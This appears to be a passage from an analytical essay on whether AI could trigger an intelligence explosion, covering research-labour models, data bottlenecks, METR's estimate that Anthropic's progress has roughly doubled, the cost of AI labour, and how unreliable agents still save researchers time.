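Davidson and Houlden imagine that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900. They assume that compute and labour have equal weight and an elasticity of 1, so there is no hard ceiling. If working in parallel caused no waste, software progress would be 30 times as fast, the square root of 900.

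But researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the number of parallel researchers raises their useful output by only about half, which reduces the speed-up to about 15. Another group surveyed five AI researchers about the same scenario, and the researchers' answers implied a speed-up of about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32, with 8 in the middle.

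They then simulated what would happen next, with these results:

| Overall AI progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

They count software as half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. If software advanced at eight times its recent pace for a year, that would produce four years of overall progress. The less dramatic outcome in the table can therefore happen without an accelerating loop, as long as progress doesn't slow down much. With an *r* of 0.6, the same initial speed-up produces only about 1.6 years of progress under their formula, because each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

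The assumption about elasticity matters more for what follows. With a *ρ* of −0.2, 900 times the labour would still speed up software progress about tenfold, consistent with the middle estimate of 8. With a *ρ* of −0.5, the speed-up would be less than fourfold, and more labour could hardly increase it.

In Interconnects, Lambert cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. Lambert also expects agents to repeat more of one another's work as their number grows. If he is right, the penalty for working in parallel would grow with the number of agents, while Davidson and Houlden's formula uses the same penalty for any number.

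The time needed to train each new generation could also limit the acceleration. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, shows that progress can't become infinite in a finite time, as some economic models predict it will, unless the time each generation takes quickly approaches zero. If a new generation always took three months, a laboratory could produce only four a year, however much better each one was. If the first took three months and every later one took half as long as its predecessor, any number of generations would fit into six months. Even with fixed intervals, growth could be faster than exponential, which might be fast enough to be worrying.

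Eth and Davidson think more efficient algorithms could make training runs progressively shorter. In another version of their model, Davidson and Houlden used some of the software gains to speed up training, and the overall conclusion stayed the same.

Their model is conservative in assuming that compute stops growing, but a company with better models can earn more and buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes this as a separate feedback loop and predicts that it will be slower, because money takes time to turn into chips and data centres.

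### Naam's missing factor of five to ten

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but thinks it would still face diminishing returns. He thinks a runaway explosion would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

A separate calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* helps show what such a figure depends on. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling training efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. The paper assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so *r* is 1. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, so each point must add about 15%.

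Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. From these figures, the paper estimates that each point has actually added about 9% to productivity, compounded. At that rate, the loop would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger, a much smaller gap than Naam's.

The next table changes two of the paper's assumptions and keeps the rest. It uses lower productivity gains, taken from a METR survey of technical workers, and a higher estimate of growth in software efficiency, tenfold a year, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI.

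| Productivity gain over 16 points | Strengthening needed if efficiency triples each year | Strengthening needed if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.8 times | none |
| 2-fold | 3.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.4-fold | 7.3 times | 3.5 times |

A low estimate of how much AI helps researchers is enough to produce a gap like Naam's. A high estimate of software progress, combined with the engineers' own reports, removes the gap. According to the paper, the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only one input to research. If compute had equal weight, even a true fourfold gain in labour productivity would only double research effort, which would put the calculation in the middle row.

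These figures are averages over a period in which models improved greatly, and the paper predicts that the gain per point will rise. It could rise suddenly as people stop being needed. If people still do half of the research work, AI can at most double the speed of research, even if the AI half takes no time. The limit rises to tenfold if people do a tenth of the work and a hundredfold if they do a hundredth.

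Naam and Davidson are partly describing different situations. Naam measures a loop in which people still do essential work, while Davidson asks what would happen once they no longer do. The weakness of today's loop is good evidence that the explosion hasn't started, but much weaker evidence about what would happen in a fully automated laboratory. They mainly disagree about whether returns to research would stay high enough after automation to sustain an explosion, and the available data can't settle that.

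Progress could also speed up only temporarily. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and progress stalls unless AI can improve the other part too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help most where results are cheap to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with the basic design of models.

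The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research as a whole resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly once it could practise on checkable problems. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work each week as a person. With fixed compute and equal weights, 50 times the labour would make software progress about seven times as fast if *ρ* were 0, but only three times as fast if it were −0.5. The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because checking a new training method can take far more compute than checking a proof.

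### Whether training data is a further limit

AI researchers might have enough chips and good ideas but too little data to train their successors. Models still need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. Transformer reports that Patel suspects making models competent in every field would take enormous numbers of recorded examples of experts at work. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to the same article, which also cites guesses that they use about 20% of their compute to generate data themselves.

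Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that a shortage in the quantity of data matters least, because software progress largely consists of getting the same ability from less compute and data. Researchers can also reuse data in many experiments.

Davidson takes data quality more seriously. Companies now improve their data by filtering human writing, paying experts for demonstrations and building practice environments from existing software. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples than any people have produced. Davidson thinks it can, by reasoning for longer or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but he expects this to be harder and to use scarce compute.

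New inventions would also lack the background material that models learn from. Today's models learned about the transformer, the standard design for language models, from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs, not just from the original paper. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist yet. The AI could write its own, but this would take time, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

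He expects both problems to slow progress without preventing acceleration, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. If successive generations would have taken 12, six and three months, and data problems made each take 50% longer, they would take 18, nine and four and a half months. Each would still take half as long as the last. But this depends on the slowdown staying at 50%. If producing better data became twice as hard with each generation, and data were the main limit, the acceleration would disappear.

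*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. If so, the historical figures behind *r* come from a period when companies could improve their models by making better use of human knowledge. Davidson accepts that this may have made forecasts too aggressive. He adds that companies are already close to the limit of human quality in many areas, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

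Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the need for data could delay an explosion by several years. Research depends on skills such as judging which experiments are worthwhile and running huge computer clusters, and much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, AI companies would need months of recordings and more time to learn how to use them. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI laboratories, says building them depends heavily on scarce human experts, and that going too fast will "just produce slop".

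Davidson answers that AI researchers would look for a learning method that needs far fewer examples. A model trained to play chess is bad at Go, but the AlphaZero learning method mastered both games. People also learn from much less data than today's models, so such a method must be possible. That doesn't show AI would find one quickly, and Reed thinks automated researchers will be worst at finding such new approaches.

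In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) also disputes that general superintelligence would follow soon after AI research is automated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise allows that AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. The gains would probably be greatest where a computer can check the results, as it can in software, mathematics and, often, hacking. A shortage of data about running hospitals or factories might delay economic change for years but do little to keep AI from getting better at breaking into computers.

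## How much AI already speeds up AI development

AI may already have sped up AI research in 2026, even though people still direct the work, whereas forecasts of an intelligence explosion mostly concern laboratories where AI does all the research. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was the main reason. Outsiders can partly check the estimated speedup, but they have much less evidence for judging whether AI was the main reason, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that claim from the published version.

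### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic didn't pay them but gave them free use of its models. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, and records of training compute, headcount and spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

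METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in 12 months as it previously made in about 23.

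Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that three of these models finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate. Part of the case for acceleration therefore depends on models that outsiders can't test.

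### Other ways to read the scores

METR repeated the analysis with different methods and got results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than theirs, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

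Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4 times the old rate, but for a different reason. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. If five of those points came from a single larger run, the other 14 would be only 1.4 times the old rate. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but that doesn't fully answer Ord's objection, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in large jumps.

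Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but readers who doubt the scores can't check that evidence.

Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists further possibilities, including that models have improved more on the tests than at other things, and that training compute has shifted towards reinforcement learning. Either would matter here, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and reinforcement learning works best on those. The essay also points out that programmers' total wages have not noticeably risen, although economists would expect them to if AI had made programmers much more productive. Total wages are weak evidence, however, about one company using models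 that nobody else has.

METR accepts that the index may exaggerate real improvement and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index can also miss progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests hardly accelerated while it was solving Millennium Prize problems. There is less evidence about messier work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* largely leaves Anthropic out of its comparison of benchmarks with real use, because the company has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

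### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to fit it together.

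Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

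METR also disclosed some problems with the process. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic has mixed incentives, because fast progress appeals to investors but also triggers safety commitments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress that is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything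 that happens in its AI development.

In August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its AI development by "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, but with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, that is not meaningfully different from 2. Cotra judged in early November that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. The company first told prospective investors that it might cross it imminently, and Rodriguez reports that the company said in a later filing that it had.

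### Why METR discounted claims of 12-fold gains

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the whole company.

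METR (2026) had already objected to evidence of this kind in May, when it found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report showed little because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make people better at estimating the effect.

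Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up work can overstate the value it adds. In its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Suppose a researcher needs an hour to draw a chart by hand and five minutes with an agent. The agent makes that task 12 times as fast, but if the researcher would not have bothered to draw the chart without it, the gain in value may be close to nothing.

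Research also needs compute for experiments, which AI assistance does not supply. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

If labour became 12 times as productive and research compute stayed the same, progress would be about 3.9 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take only a 3.5-fold gain in labour productivity. The figures from the employee polls are therefore too high to fit METR's estimate, although lower figures would fit it well.

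### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and it stresses how uncertain this is. The figure is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2.

The published case rests partly on timing, since the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role at first. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but these don't explain why it has lasted.

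AI still contributes mostly by assisting human researchers. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". According to Anthropic's figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from end to end in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

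The main rival explanation is that Anthropic is using more inputs other than AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that excludes the chips a laboratory uses for experiments. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, initially checked METR's estimate against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. Later in November, he objected to the 80% figure. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute deserves part of the credit.

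Under Greenblatt's formula, labour produces 55% of the gain when labour and research compute grow in proportion. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI labour roughly 44% of the acceleration. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and says this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula.

Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, also think much of the gain comes from growth in spending and other inputs. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, reports similar doubts among researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them observe that Anthropic's compute spending appears to be growing faster than its models' capabilities.

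AI progress can speed up even as each gain becomes more expensive. Suppose a company gains 10 index points in a year for $5 billion, and 20 points the next year for $20 billion. Its progress has doubled in speed, but the price of a point has also doubled, from $500 million to $1 billion. The speed matters most for how soon dangerous models will arrive, while the price matters for whether AI could make the same progress without a laboratory's money.

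Research compute was already rising before October 2025, so growing inputs can explain an acceleration only if they have begun to grow faster than before. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how its research compute has grown over time. Both sides could also be partly right about what deserves the credit. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, then AI caused the purchase, but the progress still depended on having those chips.

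The doubling doesn't yet amount to a self-sustaining loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes that the feedback is still too weak, though it seems to be strengthening. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### What AI labour costs

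AI labour also requires capital. According to OpenAI's figures for October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 and $5.75 million respectively, in each case more than most companies would pay the researcher.

The average must be well above the median. A tenth of researchers use at least $23,000 worth of AI a day and another 40% use at least $2,400, so the average is at least $3,260 even if the other half use nothing. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would use more than $800 million worth a year. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, but the chips its researchers are using aren't available to customers at the same time.

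An agent outside a laboratory would have to find this money itself. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a simulated year of running vending machines, which would pay for less than five days of the median OpenAI researcher's usage, or about half a day of usage at the 90th percentile. The agents that attempted six days of open-ended research each had $3,000 to spend on the model, not much more than the median OpenAI researcher uses in a day.

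Replacing people with AI also makes research more dependent on chips. In Greenblatt's formula, people supply labour and chips supply experiments. If AI supplied all the labour, labour and experiments would share the same chips, so running more AI researchers would mean running fewer experiments. The best split would give 55% of the chips to AI researchers and 45% to experiments. A laboratory that gave the researchers only 10% would progress about half as fast.

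On some tests, the price of this kind of work has fallen 13-fold in a year. If the price of the median researcher's $2,400 of usage fell as much, it would cost about $185. The laboratories would benefit from the same fall.

### Choosing better experiments

A laboratory can also get more from its chips by choosing its experiments well. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this ability in *TasteVal*, which has eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each AI model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that programming skill would not decide the result. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with 24 human experts.

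Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, so it needed about 43% of the compute to get equally far. Efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which suggests that models overtook the best human attempts around early summer 2026.

If the advantage carried over to all of a laboratory's experiments, it would be like having 2.3 times the research compute, and by Greenblatt's formula progress would be about 45% faster. Whether it would carry over is very uncertain, because there were only eight tasks, and efficiency can be compared only on tasks with measurable results. If each expert attempted only one task, there were just three attempts at each, and the best of three is much easier to beat than the best of 24.

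The result is still surprising, because agents chose their experiments badly in the open-ended research projects of August. Opus 5.5 is newer than the Opus 4.8 that ran two of those projects, which may account for much of the difference. The tasks also differ. An agent writing an original paper must first find its own question worth answering, and an agent that is good at choosing the next experiment may not be able to do that.

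### How unreliable agents save time

Agents at OpenAI fail at more than half of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours, yet researchers keep using them. This makes sense when checking a job takes much less time than doing it.

Suppose a job would take a researcher *T* hours. An agent tries it first and succeeds with probability *p*. The researcher spends *c* hours explaining the job and checking the result, and does the whole job by hand if the agent has failed. On average, the job takes the researcher:

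*c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

The agent saves time whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. If explaining and checking take half an hour, an agent is worth trying on a three-hour job as long as it succeeds more than 17% of the time. The table uses OpenAI's October success rates, with its two groups of tasks counted as three-hour and six-hour jobs.

| Time without an agent | Agent's success rate | Average time if checking takes 30 minutes | Average time if checking takes 90 minutes |
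|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 46% | 2.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 6 hours | 35% | 4.4 hours | 5.4 hours |

The researcher works about 1.4 times as fast when checks are quick, even though the agent usually fails. If checks are slow, using the agent for the shorter job wastes time. The calculation understates the agent's usefulness in one respect, because a failed attempt often contains something worth keeping.

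Automatic tests help more, because the agent can keep trying without taking up anyone's time. If four attempts at the three-hour job were independent, at least one would succeed about 91% of the time, and the researcher's average time on it would fall to about 45 minutes. Repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real saving would be smaller.

Some errors will get past the checks. If the researcher in the first row spent half an hour on each job and missed one failure in ten, each missed failure would have to waste about 19 hours, on average, to cancel out the benefit. A broken chart would waste far less time than that, but a subtle fault in a large training run could waste far more, which is a good reason for people to keep control of the most important stages.

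A researcher who spends half an hour on every three-hour job is also limited to a sixfold gain, even if the agent never fails. A laboratory could raise that limit by having agents check one another, though agents with the same weaknesses would all miss some of the same errors.

Supervision matters most on long projects. Suppose a project consists of ten three-hour jobs, each dependent on the one before. An agent that succeeds at 46% of them and never repairs a failure would finish the whole project about once in 2,400 attempts. A researcher who uses the same agent, catches every failure and redoes the work would always finish, in about 21 hours instead of the 30 it would take without the agent. An agent too unreliable to finish the project alone can therefore still speed up the researcher's work, which at a frontier laboratory may be building a model that makes fewer errors.
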